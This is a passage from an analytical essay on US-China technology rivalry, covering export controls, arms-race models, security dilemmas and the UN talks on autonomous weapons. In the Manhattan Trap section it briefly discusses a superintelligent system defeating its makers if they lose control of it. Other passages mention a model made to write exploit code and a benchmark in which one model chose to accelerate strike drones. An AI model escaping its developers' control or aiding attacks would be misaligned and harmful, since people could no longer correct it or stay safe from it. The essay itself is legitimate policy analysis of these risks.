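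Ding and Dafoe judge these choices by their own test of what makes an asset strategic, and machine tools are their clearest example of a mistake. In 1986 Washington treated the whole industry as vital to defence and persuaded Japan and other countries to limit their exports to the United States for five years. But many standard machines were available from several countries, and the agreement held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were making America less dependent on Japan. America's real dependence was on narrower products, such as machines for grinding ceramics.

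The label "high-tech" caused similar confusion. A 1986 Commerce Department report found a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries, and the finding led to a series of councils and commissions. The department had counted everything those industries made, including scales and cash registers. Counting only the high-tech products turned a $17 billion deficit for 1985 to 1988 into a $3.5 billion surplus.

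Officials also overlooked things that did matter. The Pentagon had ranked technologies by how much they would improve future weapons, so it gave little attention to a rayon fibre used in American missiles and rockets. In November 1988 the fibre's only producer, a clothing company called Avtex, announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. The armed forces would have run out of the fibre before they could approve a substitute, so the government and the aerospace industry had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open.

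The Pentagon's list included software, but officials misunderstood what software development needed. American weapons used some 400 programming languages and variants, which contributed to delays and cost overruns. The Pentagon promoted its own standard language, Ada, which isolated military programmers from a commercial industry that was advancing much faster.

Some of these examples support more intervention, since Avtex needed help before it announced its closure. Officials also chose well when they protected supercomputers more actively than steel, because firms learn a great deal from building each generation of supercomputers that helps them build the next. By 1993 American firms had 85 per cent of the European public-sector market for supercomputers.

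Ding and Dafoe judge all these decisions by their own theory and with hindsight, and present the case as an illustration rather than a proof. Japan's economic troubles later weakened its machine-tool industry anyway, so a better policy might have made little difference. Even so, the category "machine tools" was too broad to distinguish a dangerous dependence from a harmless one. Dual-use lists that have grown to include refrigerators could easily have the same problem.

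### Profit as a motive

Ding and Dafoe blame the machine-tool agreement on sincere worry about defence rather than lobbying, because the industry had too many small firms to lobby effectively. Other critics suspect that security is often an excuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the current mood "security nationalism" and argues that past American support for steel, shipbuilding, semiconductors and machine tools often undermined national security.

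Even Adam Smith accepted protection for industries that a country needs for its defence. The economists Milton and Rose Friedman agreed in principle, but wanted governments to show that a trade restriction was the cheapest way to obtain the security. They said governments seldom make this comparison. The Cato Institute opposes most protection on principle, and its examples mainly concern imports, but the Friedmans' test would apply equally well to export controls.

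The Canadian economist Ciuriak (2019), in *Economic Rents and the Contours of Conflict in the Data-Driven Economy*, makes the more ambitious claim that the technology conflict is largely about profit. In economics, "rent" is income beyond what the owner of a resource needs to keep supplying it. Ciuriak argues that states have tended to fight over the main source of rent of their time: land in the feudal era, then markets for mass-produced goods, then oil and, more recently, intellectual property. He argues that this source is now data, and that data is a major cause, perhaps the main one, of the conflict between the United States and China.

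Ciuriak (2026) gives several reasons why data is so profitable. Datasets become more valuable when a company combines them, many digital markets tip towards a single dominant firm, and that firm knows things its customers and competitors do not. CIGI's *The Data-driven Economy* (2022) explains that AI increases these profits because a company that has built the first really capable system in a field can copy it at almost no cost and sell it worldwide. Governments therefore want their own companies to build these systems first.

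A new technology also erodes the advantages of established powers. Ciuriak (*The Geopolitics of the Data-Driven Economy*, 2021) says this gave China an opening and the United States a reason to react when it did. Ciuriak and Ptashkina (*Technology Rents and the New Great Game*, 2020) go further, arguing that only technology is valuable enough to explain the scale and timing of the conflict.

This helps explain why governments also quarrel over taxes on digital platforms, which have little to do with weapons. It also fits Washington's decision to allow H200 sales to China for a share of the proceeds. It explains the original chip controls less convincingly, since they lost American companies some of their best customers. Johansen and Kruck note that the United States tightened its controls while its AI firms led the world, so it was not rescuing a failing industry. They concede that restrictions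 on Chinese drones benefited American manufacturers.

Ciuriak could answer that a government may give up sales now to protect larger profits later. That is plausible, but his theory can then explain both a ban on sales and a decision to allow them, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. His narrower point about lobbying is easier to accept. He argues that a small fraction of the technology companies' profits is enough to win over the officials who are supposed to regulate them.

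### What counts as a weaponised AI system

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that commercial interests have distorted AI controls because the US government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent. Officials warned about cyberattacks and about biological and chemical weapons, but based their rules on computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it.

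When the harm was not defined, officials could loosen a limit without showing that the danger had passed. When the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it cited the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy, and said little about weapons. Gupta and Reddie see the H200 decision as part of the same shift from security towards industrial bargaining.

Limits on computing power also miss small systems built for one purpose. Ukraine's armed forces use modest chips to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, can be used to train a model to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers.

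Gupta and Reddie would instead call an AI system weaponised if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to give one side an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, or to materially help with either. They would also include a system that could do any of this immediately or with minor changes. They would exclude a crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining before it could find military targets.

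Amazon's researchers got Claude Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Gupta and Reddie give the discovery of vulnerabilities as an example of materially helping an attacker, so Fable 5 would count as weaponised whatever Anthropic intended. But the definition would also cover the eight other models that, according to Anthropic, could write the same code, and probably most of the tools companies use to find and repair flaws in their own software. It therefore seems too broad for deciding which models need a licence.

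Gupta and Reddie propose settling such questions by independently testing what each system can do. With such tests, the government could have seen in June how little Fable 5 added to existing models, if Anthropic's comparison is right. Someone would still have to choose the score at which a model needs a licence, and companies would have as much reason to lobby over that score as over limits on chips. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers can tailor models to a test and that choosing the tests involves contested values.

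Supporters of the present rules can point out that officials can count chips and inspect data centres but cannot easily inspect what a small model does. Gupta and Reddie agree that computing power has some relevance. Their argument is also awkward for critics who simply want fewer controls, because they say industry pressure weakened the limits on chips while some dangerous small systems faced no controls at all.

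### What controls cost firms at home

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the most detailed estimate of the cost to American companies. It records when the US government added Chinese companies and institutions to its export-control lists, and uses data on business relationships to identify their American suppliers.

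They first looked at the share prices of 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 trading days after a customer joined a list, a supplier's shares fell on average 2.5 per cent further than expected from general market movements. This cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion in total.

Crosignani and colleagues then compared the suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. Over the following three years, the suppliers' revenue was 8.6 per cent lower and their employment 6.6 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, though their capital investment did not change significantly. Banks also lent them less and charged them more.

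The suppliers even dropped some Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared these customers would resell the goods or be listed later. They did not find enough new customers in the United States or friendly countries to make up for the losses, and the listed Chinese companies turned to other suppliers. Some of the cost reached ordinary investors, since mutual funds that held the suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns, according to Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*.

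The $130 billion is the sum of one-off falls in the companies' market value over more than a decade, not an annual cost. It excludes any benefit to national security. A policy that corrects a security externality should reduce the seller's profits, and Crosignani and colleagues cite theoretical work in which controls leave a country better off even though they harm its firms.

Later research suggests that the harm spreads beyond the restricted goods. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026), a paper for the US Census Bureau, examined the 2014 US controls on exports to Russia. Affected firms became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, as intended, but they also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The paper also found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more firms may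 now face such costs.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper for the European Commission's research centre, estimates from monthly trade figures for 2017 to 2024 that American controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21 per cent, about as much as an export tax of 4 to 7 per cent would have done. The customs categories in those figures also include ordinary chips that were never restricted, so the effect on advanced chips was probably greater.

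The same study partly tests Ding and Dafoe's worry that restrictions on chip-making equipment would help European and Japanese competitors. Other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.45 billion, above their earlier annual average, while American equipment exports did not change significantly.

The best evidence for defenders of export controls is in *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It compares research spending at 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and after the October 2022 controls. Spending rose by 68 per cent at the companies affected by the controls and by 27 per cent at the others. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, spending had risen by about 30 per cent in both groups.

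However, the 2022 controls applied to chips and equipment for AI data centres, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. They might have grown faster without the controls. CSIS acknowledges this, and says its results do not justify expanding controls indiscriminately.

Much wider controls could cost far more. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates that if American chipmakers lost the whole Chinese market, which was worth $77 billion to them in 2024, they would spend about $14 billion less on research in the first year and employ 80,000 fewer people. If they lost a tenth of their Chinese sales, the research cut would be just over $1 billion. ITIF does not oppose industrial policy, as its argument about potato chips showed, but it wants export controls kept to a minimum so that American chipmakers stay strong.

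These figures are simple projections. ITIF assumes that companies always spend 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research and cannot sell the chips to other buyers, so it may overstate the loss where demand exceeds supply. It also expects most of the lost sales to go to firms in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan, and only $9 billion to Chinese firms. Most of the United States' loss would therefore be a gain for its allies, although China would still be getting chips.

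In ITIF's calculation, each dollar of lost sales reduces research by the same amount, whether the chip was meant for a supercomputer or a washing machine. The security benefit of restricting a chip, however, probably depends on its use. Once a government has restricted the chips that matter most to a rival's armed forces, each further restriction probably protects the country less than the last but costs its own industry about as much.

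## The case that intervention feeds an arms race

Other critics worry more about how the rival will respond than about lost sales and jobs in a government's own industry. If China's leaders interpret American chip controls as preparation for war and arm faster, the controls could leave the United States less safe even if they cost American firms nothing.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps make others less secure and lead them to respond in kind. ISSF, a forum of security scholars, traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. A state that buys tanks to guard its border could also use them to invade its neighbour. The neighbour cannot be sure what the tanks are for, so it buys tanks too, and the first state concludes that it was right to worry. Both can end up poorer and less safe, even though neither wanted a war.

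A state can recognise its neighbour's tanks as weapons, but it cannot be sure whether its neighbour's dual-use technology is for military use. A new data centre may serve online shoppers, design missiles or do both, and a satellite photograph shows the building and its power supply but not what the chips are computing. Kot (2025) argues in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that this uncertainty is the main cause of the rivalry. The key concept is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outside observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. When distinguishability is low, an aggressive state can pass off a military programme as civilian, and a peaceful state cannot prove that its programme really is civilian. Nuclear power has long had this problem, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs.

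The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe treat distinguishability mainly as a property of the technology, but Kot argues that it also depends on the country. Taiwan has dominated advanced chip production for years without alarming Washington, whereas China's progress has greatly alarmed it. Kot attributes the difference partly to the Chinese state's influence over private firms and partly to the close ties between China's civilian and military industries. From the 1990s, American policy was to approve dual-use exports to Chinese civilians and refuse those that would directly help the armed forces. As civilian and military users became harder to tell apart, Washington moved towards restricting exports to the whole country.

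This explanation fits the sequence of American controls, but it rests on a single case, and Taiwan is also a friendly democracy that threatens nobody. By the same reasoning, China should be nervous about the United States. Kot cites research finding that the United States blends public and private institutions in military innovation even more deeply than China does. A Chinese official who reads that the Pentagon uses Grok and Claude to choose targets has good reason to see every large American data centre as a military asset.

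Protective measures can also look aggressive. In 2023 Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, said the chip controls were not meant to stifle China's modernisation. A semiconductor expert told The New York Times that five years earlier such rules would have looked like an act of war. The controls keep American technology out of Chinese weapons, but they also hold back China's whole computer industry, which is hard to see as defensive from Beijing.

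Some scholars doubt that misunderstanding does much to cause the arms race. In their view, great powers seek dominance because it is the safest position, so the United States would try to hold China back however clearly China signalled peaceful intentions. Kot prefers the security dilemma as an explanation partly because it offers policymakers more ways to reduce tension, but that is not evidence that the theory is correct.

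### Breaking into networks for defence

Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* applies the idea to hacking. An attacker who wants to disable a network during a war usually has to break into it long beforehand, because access takes time to arrange. Defenders also break into foreign networks to learn what their opponents are planning. Buchanan told Sebenius (2017) that in the 2000s the United States hacked Chinese hackers to find out who they were and how they worked, and used the information to improve its defences.

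Chinese officials who discovered that intrusion would have struggled to tell its purpose, because software planted for spying can often be used for an attack too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma*, officials might see an intrusion as the start of an attack or as routine contingency planning. Their judgement is likely to depend on how important the network is and how far they trust the intruder. American agencies now face the same question about the Chinese hackers they have found in critical networks. According to Lawfare's review of the book, states therefore break in whenever they can but treat intrusions against themselves as threats.

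*The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, a summary of Buchanan's book, lists several objections, including that victims cannot identify the intruder and that cyberattacks do not threaten a state's survival. Buchanan answers that well-equipped governments often can identify intruders, and that a threat need not be fatal to provoke a response. Another scholar, Rovner, wants a sharp line between offensive and defensive operations, and notes that ordinary people went on shopping and sharing photos online after Stuxnet. A reply in War on the Rocks objects that shopping habits reveal little about what governments fear.

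Rovner still has a point, because the United States and China have hacked each other for about two decades without fighting. Governments evidently tolerate a lot of intrusion in peacetime. They might tolerate less if they found a foreign program in a missile-warning network during a crisis over Taiwan.

### A game of restraint and arming

A simple game shows how fear alone can lead two states to arm. Each must choose whether to arm without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the values are the same for the other.

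| | Rival restrains itself | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 4 | 1 |
| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states, but a state that holds back alone gets the worst. Let p be the probability one state assigns to its rival holding back. Restraint is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.5, so restraint is the better choice if the state thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back.

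If the technology is so powerful that being caught without it is worth −2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. A state that sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival will hold back would have held back in the original game, where restraint is worth 2.8 and arming 2.6. In the more dangerous game, restraint is worth only 1.6 and arming is still worth 2.6, so the state arms even though it trusts its rival as much as before.

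Game theorists call both versions a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. If arming alone is instead worth 5 and the other values stay as in the table, each state does one point better by arming, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore arm and get 2 each, although both would get 4 if neither armed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which more trust does not help.

People who fear an arms race mostly think that states are in a trust dilemma and that intervention reduces trust. A chip ban can persuade the target that its rival has already chosen to arm, which lowers p. Advocates of agreed rules usually assume the same game and hope that inspections would raise p. Supporters of strong protection tend to reason as though states were in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a trust dilemma with a threshold too high to reach. Critics of wide controls can reply that many restricted goods, such as refrigerators,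 hardly belong in the game because a rival's having them does not change anyone's chances in a war.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the prisoner's dilemma view as a formal model. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses loses security if the other carries on. This conclusion follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for a disaster that would harm both countries. Much of the dispute is about how large such a term should be.

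### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the term is enormous for superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at almost every mental task. In November 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop human-level AI first. For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind such a race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that anyone who believes both should not want to race.

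To be decisive, the advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would not be at the winner's mercy. If it could do so, China and Russia would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Better security would not solve this, because rivals who could no longer keep pace by stealing the model would have more reason to attack.

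Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a race might avoid that danger. Rivals that had not grasped the importance of superintelligence would leave the American project alone, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. Secrecy would probably fail, since the project would need huge data centres. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

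Winning the race would also be dangerous. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and the very rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. If they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power within the United States, which could end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

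Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs to a state of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. On these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do the same, and even poor monitoring could give it that much confidence.

The threshold is low because Katzke and Futerman chose values that make racing alone nearly as bad as a mutual race. Their own example shows how a government could reason differently. If American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not, and they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement would change their minds only if it brought the chance of China building it below 10 per cent.

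The argument is also unlikely to persuade anyone who expects AI to bring gradual military gains, because it assumes a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence because they expect a project to build it to stand out from civilian work. But companies now develop their most advanced models as commercial products, so a dangerous project might look much like an ordinary one until late in its development.

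### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many others draw on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the enmity between teams.

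Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins anyway, which happens one time in n. These effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If two teams are only half as hostile, they take every precaution and the risk disappears. A policy that increases hostility between the United States and China is therefore dangerous in this model even if it does not speed up anybody's research.

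More surprisingly, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two enemies know each other's capabilities exactly, because teams that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) qualify this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, noting that states may also learn that they are far apart and compete less. The three also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much better chance of winning. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that when two rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is fairly weak, the one behind deploys a risky technology only if it catches up.

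Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and watch each other do it. Both race when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up, and at intermediate levels either can happen. Hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The conclusions differ largely because of timing. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams choose their precautions once, so information only helps them judge how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond if a rival cheats. Governments can respond too, so the later model seems the better guide to monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it about companies but think it might also apply to the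 United States and China.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them and on how much they would lose from defeat or catastrophe. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. As the harm from a catastrophe increases, they may move into a trust dilemma, and eventually each prefers to pause whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses while the state behind races to overtake it.

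This result has mixed implications for chip controls. A wider American lead might end a close race, but it might also leave China as the desperate state that takes the risks. The result also depends heavily on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition might speed up AI development. Three companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The paper takes two assumptions from a scenario: the race lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. It estimates that a common rule on research spending would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4 per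 cent. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. Gan adds that the accord six companies signed with the White House in September sets no limit on speed. The estimates illustrate the effect of competition under the paper's assumptions and are not forecasts.

Experiments offer some evidence about how people behave in a race, though not about how states do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves also raised the player's risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose unsafe moves after an opponent had done so, and when they were behind rather than ahead. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference.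 Fernández Domingos and Han found these effects of rivalry only after their planned hypotheses had failed, so the results need replication. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, unlike a catastrophe that would harm both sides.

### Giving up safety rules to win

Governments can lower safety standards across a whole industry by dropping safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing the race to China. The ban did not become law, but Abiri argues that the same reasoning has spread well beyond Washington. Each government loosens its rules because it fears that others will, and all of them become more exposed to accidents and misuse.

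Abiri questions whether deregulating AI would deliver what its supporters promise. A lead gained this way would not last, because AI capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. Regulation need not slow companies much, and clear rules can reduce uncertainty. Weaker oversight would also make it easier for hostile groups to use AI for cyberattacks, disinformation or biological weapons, so a country could become less secure even if it took the lead.

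The point about misuse is the most persuasive, since a dangerous model built at home can harm its own country first. The evidence on innovation is thinner, because much of it comes from environmental regulation. Scores on public tests are also a poor guide to military strength, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI systems begin to build their successors. Companies that want strict chip controls also argue that a lead gives the United States time to be careful, but this works only if the leader uses the time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might instead accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

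Governments can use talk of a race to justify more regulation as well as less. The US government has cited national security both to loosen domestic rules and to tighten export controls, and in June it used the same reasoning to take two American models off the market. Abiri's argument therefore applies to only one kind of intervention, the removal of safeguards. A government could accept it and still restrict chip sales.

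### Escalation by accident

Rivalry could also lead to a war that nobody chose. Ferguson (2026) observes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that only AI could react fast enough to stop an attack by 10,000 AI-controlled drones or hypersonic missiles. Once one side automates its attack, the other has to automate its defence, and as response times shorten, people have less time to exercise judgement.

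In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. An automated defence might have responded at once, for example by jamming American satellites. An automated American system could then have classified the jamming as the start of an attack and retaliated, so officials on both sides would have faced a real attack before they understood the original mistake.

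Competition makes such errors more likely because, as Kot notes, it may push governments to deploy AI weapons before testing them properly. Advice from AI could also make governments less predictable. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic games, includes a scenario in which a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous strike drones. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits. One scenario is little evidence of how either model behaves in general, but two governments that consulted different systems could misjudge each other badly.

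Automation could also prevent some accidents, since better sensors produce fewer false alarms and automated systems remove the risk that an operator panics. Governments can keep people in charge of the most serious decisions, especially the use of nuclear weapons, while automating defence against drones. The risk depends on which decisions they automate, and a government that fears being slower than its rival will be tempted to automate more.

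### Deterrence and the danger of holding back

Supporters of intervention reply that weakness is more dangerous than rivalry. They argue that a country with a clear lead in military AI can keep the peace by convincing an opponent that an attack would fail. On this view, slowing China's progress in chips makes a war over Taiwan less likely.

Jervis set out two possibilities in 1976. If the opponent is frightened, threats make it arm and reassurance calms it. If the opponent is bent on expansion, reassurance encourages it and only firmness works. A government that does not know which kind of opponent it faces can end up threatening a frightened one or reassuring an expansionist one, and low distinguishability makes it harder to find out.

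China's response also depends on the size of the American lead. A lead that makes an invasion of Taiwan likely to fail gives China reason to stay at peace, but one that threatened to make its nuclear weapons useless could give it reason to strike before the lead grew. Some supporters of an American lead have had the larger kind in mind. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoping in 2024 that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

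Another reply is that one country's restraint would let the others win. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said a one-sided halt to superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to Roussel and colleagues. Ferguson adds that Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several private companies also want the most advanced AI, and that states could easily hide software from inspectors. Ferguson invests in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, so has a financial interest in continued development. But Gan's model, in which one company's restraint achieves little, supports part of the argument.

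The reply is weaker against people who want both sides to hold back together, as Katzke and Futerman do, because it then depends on whether anyone could check that both sides were keeping to an agreement. Governments can also take some steps alone without falling behind, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons or explaining more clearly what a chip control is meant to stop.

### Whether "arms race" is the right term

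Several scholars think the term "arms race" is wrong for AI and may do harm by encouraging governments to behave as if they were in one. Kot reviews the dispute. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, reserves the term for abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries, as when Britain and Germany built battleships before the First World War. Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was far below that level, though countries might well be racing to adopt the technology across their economies.

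Justin Sherman objects to the term "arms race", arguing that AI is a broad set of techniques with many uses, developed by researchers who work across borders. Jeffrey Ding also thinks the term puts too much emphasis on states. A new battleship directly weakened the other navy, but American soldiers are no less safe if Chinese hospitals use AI to read scans. Countries also benefit from each other's civilian advances, which is rarely true of weapons.

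Kot defends "arms race" as a metaphor for competition driven by fear of falling behind, and points out that governments increasingly control the flow of chips, money and expertise that researchers depend on. Used this way, the term is easier to apply but less informative, because almost any economic rivalry between hostile states would qualify. Classic arms races were alarming because each side's weapons made the other build more, and Kot's metaphor leaves that out.

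A stricter definition of an arms race would require both sides to build up technology that armed forces can use, at an increasing rate and in response to each other. Two countries may both build data centres rapidly because customers are paying for them, in which case their spending would rise together without either reacting to the other. Evidence of a reaction would include military AI budgets that jumped after a rival's advance, internal documents that gave the rival's advance as the reason, or projects that made no commercial sense. If one country cut back and the other continued at the same pace, their rivalry would not have been driving the build-up.

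## Proposed rules for limiting technological war

Rival states can gain from agreed limits whether or not their competition counts as an arms race. Armies at war have a shared interest in sparing each other's hospitals, and governments competing over AI may share an interest in keeping it out of nuclear launch decisions. Diplomats, companies and scholars have proposed limits on weapons, hacking, exports, economic warfare and AI development. Few are legally binding, and many lack the support of the United States, China or both.

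### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols, each binding only the states that accept it. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss the contents of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening, even if a person had set the target's parameters beforehand. The draft prohibited weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It required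 "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over all other autonomous weapons. States were to provide this by limiting the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks, preventing a weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and ensuring that someone could deactivate it in time.

Much of this repeats international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict and already forbids indiscriminate weapons and deliberate attacks on civilians. The main addition is the requirement for human judgement, which governments interpret differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye declared shortly before the experts finished that the requirement set no new legal standard and did not mean constant human control. It added that nothing in the text obliged states to share source code or training data, which inspectors would probably want to see.

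The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) welcomed it as a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical divisions. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down" and blames Russia and the United States, among others. The final version drops references to ethics and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable. It also covers only humanitarian law, although the UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had affirmed that human rights law applies to these weapons too.

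The experts also removed references to design and development. This may be the most important cut for dual-use technology, because it leaves the main duties with the armed forces that use a weapon and imposes few on the companies that write its software.

The definition suits dual-use technology better. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or main function. A farm drone that soldiers had armed and programmed to hunt vehicles would therefore count, whatever its maker intended. The definition seems to exclude a weapon that soldiers send against a particular formation they themselves have identified.

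In November the CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with the experts' work. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides a transcript of the preparatory meeting where governments had set out their positions, a week after the experts finished. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. Austria wanted negotiations on a binding protocol and warned that another round of discussion would settle nothing. China asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate without saying what it should contain. In earlier talks China had favoured banning only a narrow class of weapons, including those that nobody can stop once launched.

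At the conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. The advocacy group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Because the conference decided by consensus, these states could not outvote the opponents.

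The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch had already said in March that the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement would realistically pass without one.

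In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed much stricter rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Under the law of war, a civilian object can also become a lawful target because of how the enemy uses it. The proposal would stop an autonomous weapon from attacking a commercial data centre that also serves an army, though a human commander might still lawfully order an attack on it with other weapons.

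Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as states did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

### Other military uses of AI

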